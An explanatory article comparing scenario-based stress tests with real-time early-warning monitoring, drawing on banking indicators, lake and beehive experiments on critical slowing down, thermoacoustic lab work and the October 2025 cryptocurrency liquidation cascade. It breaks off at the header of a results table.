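# Real-time monitoring and early-warning indicators as alternatives to scenario-based stress tests

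## Foreseeing failures and watching for them

Stress testing and live monitoring are two ways to protect a complex system, such as a banking sector, a power grid or a fishery, from collapse. In a scenario-based stress test, analysts choose a hypothetical shock in advance and work out what would fail under it. In live monitoring, they measure the running system continuously or at frequent intervals to detect trouble as it builds. Financial authorities do both. The choice between them matters most for failures caused by interactions among many parts, because no single part shows the fault. It has recently come up again in a dispute over stress tests for AI agents, which plan and carry out actions such as trades or payments with limited human approval.

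An interaction failure is a system-wide failure that the parts cause by reacting to one another, even when each part works as designed. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each has a sensible rule for limiting its losses. The first sells when the price is 5% below its starting level, the second at 6%, and so on up to 14% for the tenth. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. A 4% fall triggers no sales. A 5% fall makes the first fund sell, which deepens the fall to 6% and makes the second sell, and this continues until all ten have sold and the price is down 15%. An inspector who examined any one fund would find nothing wrong, because each followed its rule.

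Banks present the same difficulty on a larger scale. They are connected in so many ways that the sum of their individual losses does not measure the vulnerability of the whole system (International Monetary Fund [IMF], 2015). To add the losses up correctly, an analyst would need to know how each balance sheet depends on the others.

### The case for scenarios and the case for watching

Stress testing came to finance from engineering. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012), a review from the Bank for International Settlements, breaks any such test into four elements: the exposures under stress, a scenario that defines the outside shock, a model that turns the shock into consequences, and a measure of the outcome. A typical test takes the balance sheets of a group of banks, assumes a deep recession, estimates how many borrowers would default, and calculates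 how much capital each bank would have left.

The main advantage of stress tests is that they give banks time to prepare. A test can be run in a quiet year, and a bank that does badly then has months to build up its buffers. Analysts can also examine states that have never occurred, which no sensor can measure. In a "reverse" stress test, they search for the shock that would do the most damage. Borio and colleagues add that a shared scenario gives economists, risk managers and loan officers a common language and exposes gaps in the data. They say the tests also work well once a crisis has begun, when the weak spots are already visible and the authorities need to know how much capital to inject.

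Scenarios handle reactions much less well. An analyst who applies a 5% loss to each of the ten funds and stops there will find only small losses. A model has to feed every sale back into the price to arrive at 15%. Borio and colleagues found that most bank stress tests of their day left out such feedback and the more sophisticated ones captured only part of it, because it depends on how market participants behave under strain, which is very hard to model. The most comprehensive attempt they found, the Bank of England's RAMSI model, based some of its feedback on rules of thumb calibrated to past crises. When the modelled feedback is weak, testers must assume an enormous shock to produce any damage, even though an unstable system is one that an ordinary shock can bring down.

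The case for monitoring is strongest where failures are hard to foresee, because an observer of the live system needs no list of imagined failures and no theory of how participants will behave. Measured prices, voltages or animal numbers already reflect what participants are doing. Ecologists have taken this idea furthest. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, explain that many ecosystems have no reliable specific model, so researchers look for generic signs of approaching collapse, such as rising variance or critical slowing down (ever slower recovery from small disturbances). In finance, Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2013), in *Financial Stability Monitoring*, argue that shocks are difficult to predict and may come from places that regulators do not control. They prefer to track conditions that amplify shocks, such as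 heavy borrowing, short-term funding of long-term assets, and dense connections between firms. Their programme also includes supervisory stress tests among its tools, so the two approaches overlap in practice.

Generic signs are also vague. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), a review of the ecological work, concludes that they can indicate that a system is approaching instability, but not when the change will come, how large it will be or what form it will take. Some transitions give no such signal, for instance when a sudden external shock or a chance fluctuation tips the system over. Anyone who relies on generic signs therefore avoids having to imagine specific scenarios, but still assumes that the failure will approach in a particular way.

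### Slow indicators, fast alarms and automatic protection

The word "monitoring" covers three activities that work on very different timescales. Slow vulnerability indicators measure how far a shock would spread if one came. For the ten funds, useful indicators would be how many have selling rules and how far apart their triggers are, which a regulator could check every few months. A real example is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to national output and that ratio's long-run trend. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann count a signal as correct if the gap crosses its threshold at any time in the three years before a crisis, and they do not expect it to pinpoint the date.

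Fast alarms for people work over minutes or hours. They show an operator or a trader a current measurement, and that person must decide what it means. Automatic protection uses equipment or rules that act when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. For example, a stock exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading after prices fall by a set amount. Automatic protection is the quickest of the three, but it still requires imagination, since somebody has to choose the threshold and the response beforehand, usually by thinking through possible faults.

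A leading indicator, such as the crowding of the ten funds' selling rules, changes before the failure starts, while a coincident indicator, such as the falling price, changes only as the failure happens. Borio and colleagues show that several measures of system-wide risk based on market prices were unusually low in the run-up to the 2008 crisis and signalled trouble only once open market stress had emerged in mid-2007. A coincident signal comes too late for a supervisor who wants banks to raise capital, which takes a year or more, but it may be good enough for a device that acts within a second.

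### Usable warning

Lead time is the time between the first detectable signal and the failure. Much of it goes on getting ready to act, so the more telling quantity is what remains:

*usable warning = lead time − (time to sample + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act)*

In a hypothetical control room, a signal becomes detectable 20 minutes before a failure. The instruments report every 5 minutes, the rules require a second reading before anyone raises the alarm, and the people in charge need 10 minutes to decide. If the signal appears just after a report, the next report picks it up 5 minutes later, a second reading confirms it 5 minutes after that, and the decision takes the remaining 10 minutes, leaving no time to act. If the signal coincides with a report, the operators have 5 minutes to act. Whether that is enough depends on whether they can pull a switch or must send a crew.

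The same subtraction applies to banks, but in years. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, an early draft of a BIS study, conclude that a signal needs to come at least a year and a half to two years ahead. Statistics arrive late, policymakers like to watch a trend for a while before they respond, and banks then have a year to comply with a higher capital requirement under the international rules. A signal can also come too early, because booms are popular and a supervisor who tightens the rules more than about five years before any trouble will face political pressure to stop. Aldasoro and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, one could leave the last year before a crisis out of the assessment, because by then it is too late for major preventive steps.

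How long the action takes depends on what the responsible people can change. *Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) summarises a 2009 study in which Biggs, Carpenter and Brock tested this on a model of a fishery's food web. The warning indicators rose strongly only once the ecosystem had begun to shift. Managers could still avert the change at that point if the cause was fishing pressure, which they can cut quickly, but the indicators usually came too late if the remedy was gradual, such as restoring shoreline habitat.

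An indicator's lead time also varies. Experiments on thermoacoustic instability, in which heat and sound reinforce each other until a gas breaks into sustained oscillation, suggest that lead time shrinks when the system approaches instability faster. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports an inverse power law between lead time and the rate of approach, with almost the same exponent wherever the experimenters set the alarm threshold. A warning time measured during a slow decline may therefore be a poor guide to the warning time in a fast one.

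Nuclear regulators have turned this reasoning into a rule. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets the threshold at about 30 minutes. If a fault develops faster than that, safety systems should start automatically, and nobody should need to intervene in the meantime. The plant's owner must show that operators have enough time to detect and diagnose a fault, then plan and complete a response. Engineering models of the fault provide the time available, while task analysis, simulation or observation of staff at work provides the time required. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operator becomes aware of the problem, whereas the association of western European regulators counts from the event that caused it, so the European half-hour also has to cover detection. Owners of simpler facilities may argue for a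 different figure, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced a revision of the underlying principles, with the final version due in December 2026. Under the present standard, the invented control room should not rely on its operators, because they have only 20 minutes.

### Detection, false alarms and base rates

Judging an early-warning indicator requires both its detection rate, the share of failures that an alarm precedes, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless periods in which it gives an alarm. The detection rate alone is not enough, because an indicator that always gave the alarm would never miss a failure. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

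The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detecting failures and raising false alarms by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) explains how to read it. At the lower left corner, the threshold is so high that no alarm ever sounds, and at the upper right, an alarm sounds at every step. Random guessing produces the diagonal between these corners. A perfect indicator would reach the upper left corner, detecting every failure with no false alarms. The area under the curve summarizes an indicator's performance as a single number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect indicator.

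Aldasoro and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the British credit-to-GDP gap and the banking crises of 1991 and 2007. With a threshold of 9 percentage points, the gap gave a signal before both crises, along with a number of false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 points the signal for 2007 disappears and the detection rate drops to one half. Across all the countries they study, the area under the curve for this gap stays between 0.75 and 0.81 throughout the three years before a crisis. The debt service ratio, which compares borrowers' repayments with their income, scores 0.84 one quarter ahead, when there is little time to act, but only 0.69 three years ahead.

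Ecological indicators can do much worse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population on its way to collapse, took 40 measurements, and looked for rising variance. With false alarms in 5% of stable cases, this method detected 25% of collapses. Detecting 90% raised the false-alarm rate to 49%. For an experimental population of water fleas, the detection rate at 5% false alarms was also 5%, which is no better than chance. These conditions were favourable, since the calculations assumed exactly the type of collapse the indicator is meant to catch.

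Even a good ROC curve leaves out the base rate, which is how often failures happen. Suppose the chance of failure in any period is 1%, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. In 10,000 periods there will be 100 failures, 90 of which set off an alarm, and 9,900 harmless periods, 990 of which also set one off. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are real, so an operator who has learned to ignore them will be right eleven times out of twelve.

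Requiring a second reading to confirm each alarm makes alarms more reliable. If the errors in successive readings were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 1% and the detection rate to 81%, and 45% of confirmed alarms would be real. But successive readings tend to share their errors, so the gain is smaller, and waiting for confirmation uses up some of the lead time.

Warnings from slow indicators are more likely to be followed by a crisis, because a three-year window is far more likely to contain one than a single short period is. Two thirds of crises followed a breach of the threshold, but this figure is easily mistaken for the likelihood of a crisis after a breach, which was around 50% in Aldasoro and colleagues' sample.

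How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what they cost. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the ecological methods, accepts a large number of them if a missed collapse would cost more. Drehmann and Juselius make the condition exact. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis, *R* the cost of taking precautions, and *E* the loss that those precautions avoid if the crisis comes. The best threshold lies where the slope of the ROC curve equals

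*((1 − p) / p) × R / (E − R)*

With *p* at 1% and *E* at 100 times *R*, the slope is 1, so the supervisor should lower the threshold until one more percentage point of false alarms adds only one more point of detection. With *E* at 20 times *R*, the slope is about 5, and the supervisor should stop much sooner. If the indicator carries no information, the supervisor should either always take precautions (when *R* is less than *p* times *E*) or never take them. Permanent precautions amount to a minimum standard, such as a capital requirement, which may well be the better choice for a rare and ruinous failure with poor indicators.

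Looking for good indicators in famous disasters is risky. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that had collapsed by chance, with no gradual approach to detect, and found that common warning statistics produced an elevated rate of false positives. A researcher who studies only systems known to have collapsed will mistake these false positives for successful warnings. A signal that preceded a collapse is weak evidence for an indicator until researchers have also counted how often the same signal appeared without a collapse following.

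Whether monitoring could have prevented a particular failure depends on what it measured and how often, how early it gave a signal, how fast the failure progressed, and who or what could still act in the time that remained.

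## Slow recovery as a warning sign: a lake and a beehive

Critical slowing down has a clearer theory behind it than most leading indicators, and ecologists have tested it on whole lakes. Small disturbances, such as a cold week or heavy rain, constantly affect lakes and animal populations. A lake or population recovers from them more slowly as it nears a tipping point, so a measured slowdown in recovery is a possible sign of trouble.

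### Why recovery slows

The theory usually starts from a fold bifurcation, the most studied kind of tipping point. A system near a fold has two resting states, one stable and one unstable. As conditions worsen, the two states move toward each other, meet and disappear, and the system shifts to a more distant state. In a fish population, the unstable state may be the smallest stock that can still replace its losses. Heavier fishing lowers the normal stock and raises this minimum until the two meet and the population collapses.

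Close to the fold, all such systems follow approximately the same equation:

*dx/dt = p − x²*

Here *x* is the state of the system and *p* is the safety margin, which shrinks slowly as conditions worsen. The right-hand side is zero at two equilibria, *x* = √*p* (stable) and *x* = −√*p* (unstable), which meet when *p* reaches zero.

Suppose a knock moves the system a small distance *y* from its stable state, so that *x* = √*p* + *y*. Substituting this into the equation gives *dy/dt* = −2√*p* × *y* − *y*². For a small knock the *y*² term is negligible, and the disturbance fades at the recovery rate *r* = 2√*p*. As the margin shrinks to zero, so does *r*.

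Nobody has to push a lake to measure this, because the weather does the pushing. With random shocks of strength *σ*, the disturbance follows

*dy = −r y dt + σ dW*

where *dW* stands for the shocks. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, explain how to recover *r* from a series of measurements. Between two readings, a disturbance shrinks to a fixed fraction of its size, and new shocks add to what is left. That fraction is the lag-1 autocorrelation:

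*lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−r × sampling interval)*

The variance follows from a balance. In each unit of time the shocks add *σ*² to it, while recovery removes 2*r* times the variance, because a deviation that shrinks at rate *r* has a square that shrinks at rate 2*r*. The two cancel when

*variance = σ² / 2r*

If *r* falls from 1 to 0.1 per day and readings are daily, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance grows tenfold, from 0.5*σ*² to 5*σ*², although the shocks are no bigger than before.

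Most of this change comes late. Since *r* depends on the square root of the margin, a tenfold fall in *r* takes a hundredfold fall in *p*:

| Share of the safety margin used up | Recovery rate per day | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10.0 |

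Halfway to the fold, the variance is up by only 40%, which is easy to miss in a short record.

The change in autocorrelation also depends on the sampling interval. In this example, it would rise from almost zero to 0.37 with readings every ten days, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 with readings every quarter of an hour, which would be hard to detect. Slow recovery also makes each stretch of data less informative. When *r* is 0.1 per day, a disturbance takes ten days to fade to about a third of its size, so four weeks of data cover fewer than three recoveries.

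Du Plessis and colleagues list the assumptions behind using slow recovery as a warning sign. The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation at which a resting state loses its stability. The noise must be weak and simple, typically uncorrelated over time. The data must be good and frequent enough to reveal the recovery rate. The system must also be near enough to the bifurcation for the simple equation to hold, and conditions must change in a consistent direction. Violating any of these assumptions can lead to missed collapses or false alarms, and it is often unclear how to check whether a system satisfies them.

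### Experiments on whole lakes

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) destabilised a lake's food web to see whether the predicted warning signs would appear. Peter Lake was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The researchers expected that adding more largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, would reduce their numbers and let larger zooplankton take over. They expected the algae to then swing up and down until a new food web settled. The shift would come from interactions between the species, with each still feeding and hiding as it normally would.

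Peter Lake held 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches in June and July 2009. The adults also produced nearly 1,300 young in 2009. The team used a nearby lake that bass already dominated as a reference. Both lakes had the same weather, so an outside disturbance should have appeared in both. The reference lake also indicated what Peter Lake would look like after the change. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a stand-in for the amount of algae, every five minutes. The team computed most of its warning statistics from the previous 28 days of daily chlorophyll values.

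The estimated recovery rate in Peter Lake was close to zero, and the autocorrelation close to one, for most of July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, while the reference lake showed no sign of an outside shock. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll. On this basis, Carpenter and colleagues report a warning more than a year before the transition was complete.

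However, the year of warning is measured to the end of the transition. The food web was already reorganising in July 2009, and the paper describes the warnings as discernible while the transition was under way. A manager who wanted to stop the change before it began would have had much less than a year's warning, and perhaps none. The team did not try a response at that point, so the experiment could not show whether one would still have worked.

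Conditions were also about as good as an outdoor experiment allows. The researchers changed the lake slowly, measured it very often and had a second lake for comparison. They say they designed the experiment to maximise the chance of detecting a signal. Carpenter says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things. That may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

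*Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017) describes a later experiment that tested the response to early warnings. A team led by the environmental scientist Michael Pace gradually added nutrients to one lake to provoke a bloom of cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae. It left a second lake alone and enriched a third continuously. The team had set the alarm levels for its indicators beforehand, so it could not choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

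When the indicators crossed those levels, the researchers stopped adding nutrients. The algae declined quickly, and the lake came to resemble the one that had received no nutrients. A large bloom formed in the lake where they kept adding nutrients. Pace told the University of Virginia that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is better evidence than the bass experiment that a warning can be usable, because Pace's team acted on it in time. But the team controlled the supply of nutrients and could shut it off as soon as the alarm came, so it had almost the whole lead time to act. Nutrients from farmland or a city are much harder to stop within two weeks. Pace says the approach can work if rapid cuts in nutrients or treatments for algae are possible. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), he adds that reducing nutrients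 from the start would be better than relying on warnings.

The lead time also varies. In another enrichment experiment, a bloom formed in Peter Lake after 70 days, and the variability and autocorrelation of the algal pigment readings showed a significant rise more than 55 days before it began. A lake manager who counted on that much notice could be unprepared if the warning came only two weeks ahead.

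### Ten beehives

The lake experiments show that the signal can exist in nature, but not whether it distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that will not. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examines that question in honeybee colonies. Earlier research had proposed that beekeepers could watch for the signal in the temperature inside the hive, which a cheap sensor can record without disturbing the bees.

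They first asked whether a colony has the right kind of tipping point. In the simplest of their three models, the queen's eggs supply young hive bees, hive bees turn into foragers, and foragers die at a rate the modeller can raise. The other two models add food stores and extra deaths among young bees. In all three, the colony fails through a transcritical bifurcation, in which the healthy state shrinks smoothly to zero instead of vanishing while the colony is still large. Recovery also slows near this kind of bifurcation, so a signal should exist, but the colony's visible shrinking already gives a simpler warning.

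The health of a single bee is a better candidate for a fold, according to a separate analysis of how parasites, toxins and nutrition affect it. But every reliable way to measure a bee's health currently kills the bee.

The next test used simulated colonies, for which perfect records are available. Proverbio and colleagues raised the foragers' death rate in small steps towards the critical value and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose significantly from step to step. With one year of data per step, they found no lasting significant signal at any sampling frequency, from ten readings a day to one every 200 days. With about 1,600 days of data per step, significant signals emerged if readings were taken more often than every 100 days. The simulation left out seasons, which would complicate detection in real colonies. A colony with a bad mite infestation can collapse within one or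 two years, before that much data could be collected.

The real data came from northern Italy in 2018. Five hives received treatment against *Varroa* mites, and five others, 4 kilometres away, did not. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. Sensors in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. This should have been a fairly easy test, because almost any effect of the mites on temperature would have helped separate the two groups.

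Variance and autocorrelation often did rise in the infested hives, as the theory predicts. They also rose in healthy ones. Proverbio and colleagues scored the trends by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

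A score of 0.32 means that rising variance was more typical of the hives that did well. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, but even that was a weak guide. When the researchers picked the alarm level that best separated the hives in hindsight, all five healthy hives still set off the alarm. When they used daily averages, two of the infested hives never set it off.

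Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, and the study cannot give firm lead times because nobody recorded the exact dates on which the colonies died. Its explanations for the poor result are still plausible. Temperature is a loose proxy for the number of bees, and in several hives it stayed steady for weeks while the colony shrank. An infestation may also worsen too quickly for the slow-change assumption to hold. Background fluctuations in temperature were already strongly correlated over time, which masks any extra correlation caused by slower recovery.

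Proverbio and colleagues do not dismiss the idea altogether. An imperfect alarm a month ahead could still help a beekeeper if the response, such as inspecting the hive or treating it for mites, takes little time or money.

### Collapses without slowing, and slowing without collapse

Even perfect data would not help with some failures. A sudden outside shock, such as a jump in fishing effort in a single season, can push a healthy system past its threshold. The system recovered normally from small disturbances until then, so there was nothing to detect. A system can also cross the threshold through an unlucky run of ordinary fluctuations, with no change in its recovery rate. Conditions can change so fast that the system passes its tipping point before anyone has collected enough readings to see a trend. And if conditions change faster than the system can follow, it may tip even though its resting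 state never becomes unstable, which is called rate-induced tipping.

Some gradual changes also lead to collapse without the usual signs. *Early warning signals* describes a model of a prey population that fluctuates chaotically. As predation increases towards the level that wipes out the prey, the variance of the population falls, so an observer waiting for it to rise would conclude that the danger was receding. In another model, with juveniles, adults and predators, the signs appeared only in the juvenile numbers, and only when the random shocks hit the juveniles alone. Whether a warning appears can therefore depend on what is measured.

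False alarms happen too. A prey population under heavier grazing may decline smoothly, with no tipping point, and still recover more slowly for a time. Its variance and autocorrelation then rise and later fall again. During the rise, an observer may be unable to tell this harmless decline from one that leads to collapse.

Chance collapses also make famous disasters a poor test of indicators. Boettiger and Hastings compare the bias to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person matches a description with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In a 1968 case, the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. In a city of millions, several people might match, so a matching person could well be innocent even when the chance that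 any one innocent person matches is tiny. Treating rising variance before a known collapse as proof of an approaching tipping point is the same mistake.

In their simulation, they kept every condition constant and selected 266 populations that happened to die out anyway. Such populations tend strongly to return to normal, so they can cross the threshold only in a quick run of losses. During that run, each reading resembles the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation, and the readings lie far from the average, which raises the variance. Many of the 266 therefore seemed to show a warning sign, although nothing had gradually deteriorated. Cutting off the final plunge does not solve the problem, because nobody can tell where it began without knowing the system's true resting state.

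The lake experiments avoid this trap, since the researchers chose their lakes before anything happened. So does the beehive study, which includes the survivors.

### How much data a reliable alarm needs

Researchers often measure a rising indicator with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and around 0 if there is no trend. A high *τ* is weak evidence of an approaching transition. In their study of detection limits, Boettiger and Hastings found a *τ* of 0.7 for autocorrelation in a simulated population that was stable. Simple statistics also performed poorly with more data. For an ice-core record of a past glaciation with 121 data points, three times as many as in their simulated example, rising variance detected only 5.4% of transitions at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

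Boettiger and Hastings got much better results with a more specific test. They fitted two equations to each series, one for a stable system and one for a system approaching a fold, and compared how well each explained the data. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, this test detected 61% of the simulated collapses, 34% of those in the water-flea experiment and all of those in the glaciation record. But to detect 90% of the simulated collapses, it needed a false-alarm rate of 55%, slightly worse than variance alone. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers generated the test series from the same two equations that the method chooses between, and a real system may follow neither.

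Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, looks instead at how the variance rises. Near a fold, it should accelerate as shown in the table of safety margins, whereas strengthening noise may produce a steady increase. His method gives an alarm only when an accelerating curve fits clearly better than a straight line three times in a row. It gave the alarm before the tipping point in all 100 simulated runs towards a fold. But the earliest alarms predicted that the tipping point was much closer than it was, and the method needed 100 readings at each of up to 50 successive stages of deterioration. At one reading a day, 50 stages would take more than 13 years.

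### Faster change leaves less warning

Slow recovery takes time to measure, so the faster a system deteriorates, the less warning it can give. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* measures this limit in a one-metre duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When the mesh gets hot enough, the air flowing through the duct abruptly starts to oscillate loudly, which is called thermoacoustic instability. The change is a Hopf bifurcation, a tipping point where a steady state gives way to a cycle. Similar oscillations can seriously damage a rocket engine or gas turbine.

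The experimenters raised the voltage across the mesh at different speeds and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second. Variance was almost useless as a warning, since it shot up only as the oscillation began. Autocorrelation rose well before. They set the alarm at an autocorrelation of 0.4, a level that the quiet duct never reached, and measured the time from the alarm to the sharpest growth of the oscillation. The exact form of the inverse power law was

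*warning time ∝ (rate of voltage increase)^−0.76*

with an uncertainty of 0.10 in the exponent. Doubling the rate therefore cuts the warning time by about 40%, and a tenfold increase leaves only about a sixth of it. Suppose a slow ramp gives 10 seconds of warning and a controller needs 2 seconds to confirm the signal and cut the power. At ten times the speed the warning lasts about 1.7 seconds, and none of it is usable.

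A fast ramp may also make the warning look more generous than it is, because the alarm comes further ahead of the oscillation when the gap is measured in heating power rather than time. This is partly because the system takes time to respond. Under very slow heating, the oscillation started at about 600 watts. When the voltage rose by 120 millivolts per second, it started about 470 watts higher, so the duct had passed its tipping point well before anyone could hear the oscillation.

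This exponent may not apply to lakes, markets or power grids. The duct was also an unusually clean system. Its background noise was so nearly random from one reading to the next that its autocorrelation was close to zero, which was not true of the beehives.

### Trained detectors and forecasts with a deadline

Deep-learning detectors learn to recognise approaching tipping points from simulated examples, so nobody has to choose a single statistic in advance. Earlier detectors can outperform variance and autocorrelation on data similar to their training data, but Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) report in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* that these detectors do not generalise well to other systems.

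They trained their own detector, TipPFN, on about 120,000 randomly generated systems. In each one, a small system with a fold, transcritical or Hopf bifurcation drove a larger network of noisy variables. Some runs moved towards the tipping point, some moved away and some did neither. TipPFN learned from these examples to estimate what fraction of the safety margin was left. It can also use a few earlier recordings of the same system for comparison, much as Carpenter's team used a second lake.

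Sevinchan and colleagues tested TipPFN on 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, some simulated and some real, including epileptic seizures and a power-grid blackout. On average it detected transitions earlier and more accurately than the classical indicators or the earlier trained detectors. It also worked on kinds of tipping absent from its training, including rate-induced tipping, an advance on variance and autocorrelation, which often fail in such cases.

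False alarms remain likely where a system differs from the training examples in a more basic way. Every system that TipPFN trained on had a tipping point, even if a particular run stayed far from it. The smoothly declining prey population has none, so an estimate of its remaining margin would be meaningless but could still look alarming. Proverbio and colleagues have a related doubt about trained detectors in general, because many learn from simulations with standard assumptions about noise and slowing down that hive temperatures do not satisfy. Even a detector with an excellent ROC curve can give mostly false alarms if collapses are rare.

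Du Plessis and colleagues focus on turning a trend into a forecast that someone can check. The forecast "the system will tip within five years" can turn out to be wrong, whereas "the system is losing resilience" cannot, because the collapse may always come later. They argue that nobody can measure the skill of a warning without a time limit, and that longer limits call for more caution, since the forecaster must assume that the present trend will continue.

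Like Drehmann and Juselius, they set the alarm threshold according to how expensive or disruptive the response is, and they count the lost credibility of later warnings as part of the harm from a false alarm. Two people watching the same lake may therefore need different thresholds. Someone who can respond by closing a beach for a day can accept many more false alarms than someone who must pay farmers to stop using fertiliser.

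Acting on a warning can also make the indicator less reliable. The usual statistics may fail when several influences push a system in opposite directions, and a partial remedy adds another influence. If a lake manager reduces nutrients slightly and the variance then falls, that drop alone is not enough to be sure the lake is safer.

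## Seven cryptocurrency crashes searched for warnings

Cryptocurrency markets crash often and their exchanges publish detailed data, so researchers can compare several crashes minute by minute. They can check whether these markets recover more slowly from small disturbances before a crash, as some lakes do before they collapse.

### How one forced sale leads to another

Much cryptocurrency trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader puts up only part of the contract's value as collateral, known as margin. Some exchanges allow positions worth up to 125 times the margin, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock-index futures in Chicago.

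Suppose a trader puts up $5,000 in margin to hold $100,000 of Bitcoin. A 5% fall would wipe out the margin, so the exchange's software sells the position earlier, say at a 4% fall, for whatever price it can get. Traders call this a liquidation. The sale lowers the price a little, perhaps enough to trigger another trader's liquidation. The ten funds in the opening example fail in the same way, but here the exchange sets the selling rule.

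The exchange can complete all this before the owner can react, as FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes. These markets also never close, so the owner may be asleep. If losses exceed the margin and the exchange cannot cover the gap, it may also forcibly close winning positions, which is called auto-deleveraging. A trader who held a winning position to offset risks elsewhere then loses that protection during the crash.

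### The cascade of 10 October 2025

On 6 October 2025, the total value of open cryptocurrency futures reached a record $220 billion, according to the crypto firm Galaxy. Four days later, President Trump threatened a "massive increase" in tariffs on Chinese goods, and by midday the mood in the stock market had changed sharply, according to Fortune (2025). Late that afternoon, he announced an additional 100% tariff (Ma, 2025).

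The data vendor Amberdata reconstructed the day using data from nine exchanges. It puts the tariff announcement at 14:57 UTC and the start of the cascade at 20:50, and asks why the market took more than five hours to crash. Much of the delay is probably explained by there having been two announcements. Trump threatened the tariff mid-morning Washington time, and announced the 100% rate in the late afternoon, around when the cascade began.

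In the nearly eight hours before 20:50, the nine exchanges liquidated $0.92 billion of positions. In the next 40 minutes they liquidated $6.93 billion, including $3.21 billion in the minute of 21:15. Meanwhile, offers to buy Bitcoin within half a percent of the market price shrank from about $54 million early in the day to $170,000 at the lowest point, so even a modest forced sale could move the price sharply. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from the day's high to its low, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and several smaller coins briefly lost over 60%.

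Amberdata's total is $9.89 billion. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues, 2026) cites reports covering the whole market that put the total at more than $19 billion, across roughly 1.6 million accounts.

The trigger is still in dispute. Many traders on Binance, a large exchange, had posted other crypto tokens as collateral. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* blames Binance for valuing one of them, USDe, from the exchange's own thinly traded market, which cut the value of traders' collateral and forced more sales. According to AMBCrypto, Binance says the abnormal prices occurred between 21:36 and 22:15, after the worst minute. If so, the mispricing worsened the crash but did not start it. Amberdata, however, attributes the start at 20:50 to a collapse in collateral.

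Someone who noticed the cascade as it began had 25 minutes to act before its worst minute. Not everyone could use that time, because Binance limited automated access as traffic rose, and some traders could not cancel orders or add margin.

### Thirty-nine ways to look for a trend

In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) looked for early warnings of seven Bitcoin crashes from May 2022 to October 2025, using about two months of Binance data around each. The data included prices for every minute and four other series for every five minutes. The first was open interest, the total value of outstanding contracts. The next two compared bets on a rise with bets on a fall, one among all accounts and the other among the largest traders. The fourth, the taker ratio, compared buying with selling by traders who accept the price on offer instead of waiting for a better one.

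For each series, he took the logarithm and subtracted its average over the preceding hours, which left the short-term fluctuations. He calculated their variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in a moving window, then used Kendall's *τ* to test whether each indicator rose in the days before the crash. The averaging period ranged from about 2 to 16 hours, the moving window from half an hour to 4 hours, and the period tested before the crash from one to three days. These choices gave 39 usable combinations. A real signal should appear in most of them, so a rise found in only a few would probably be due to chance.

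The table gives the percentage of settings in which autocorrelation rose significantly:

| Crash | Price | Open interest | All accounts | Largest traders | Taker ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
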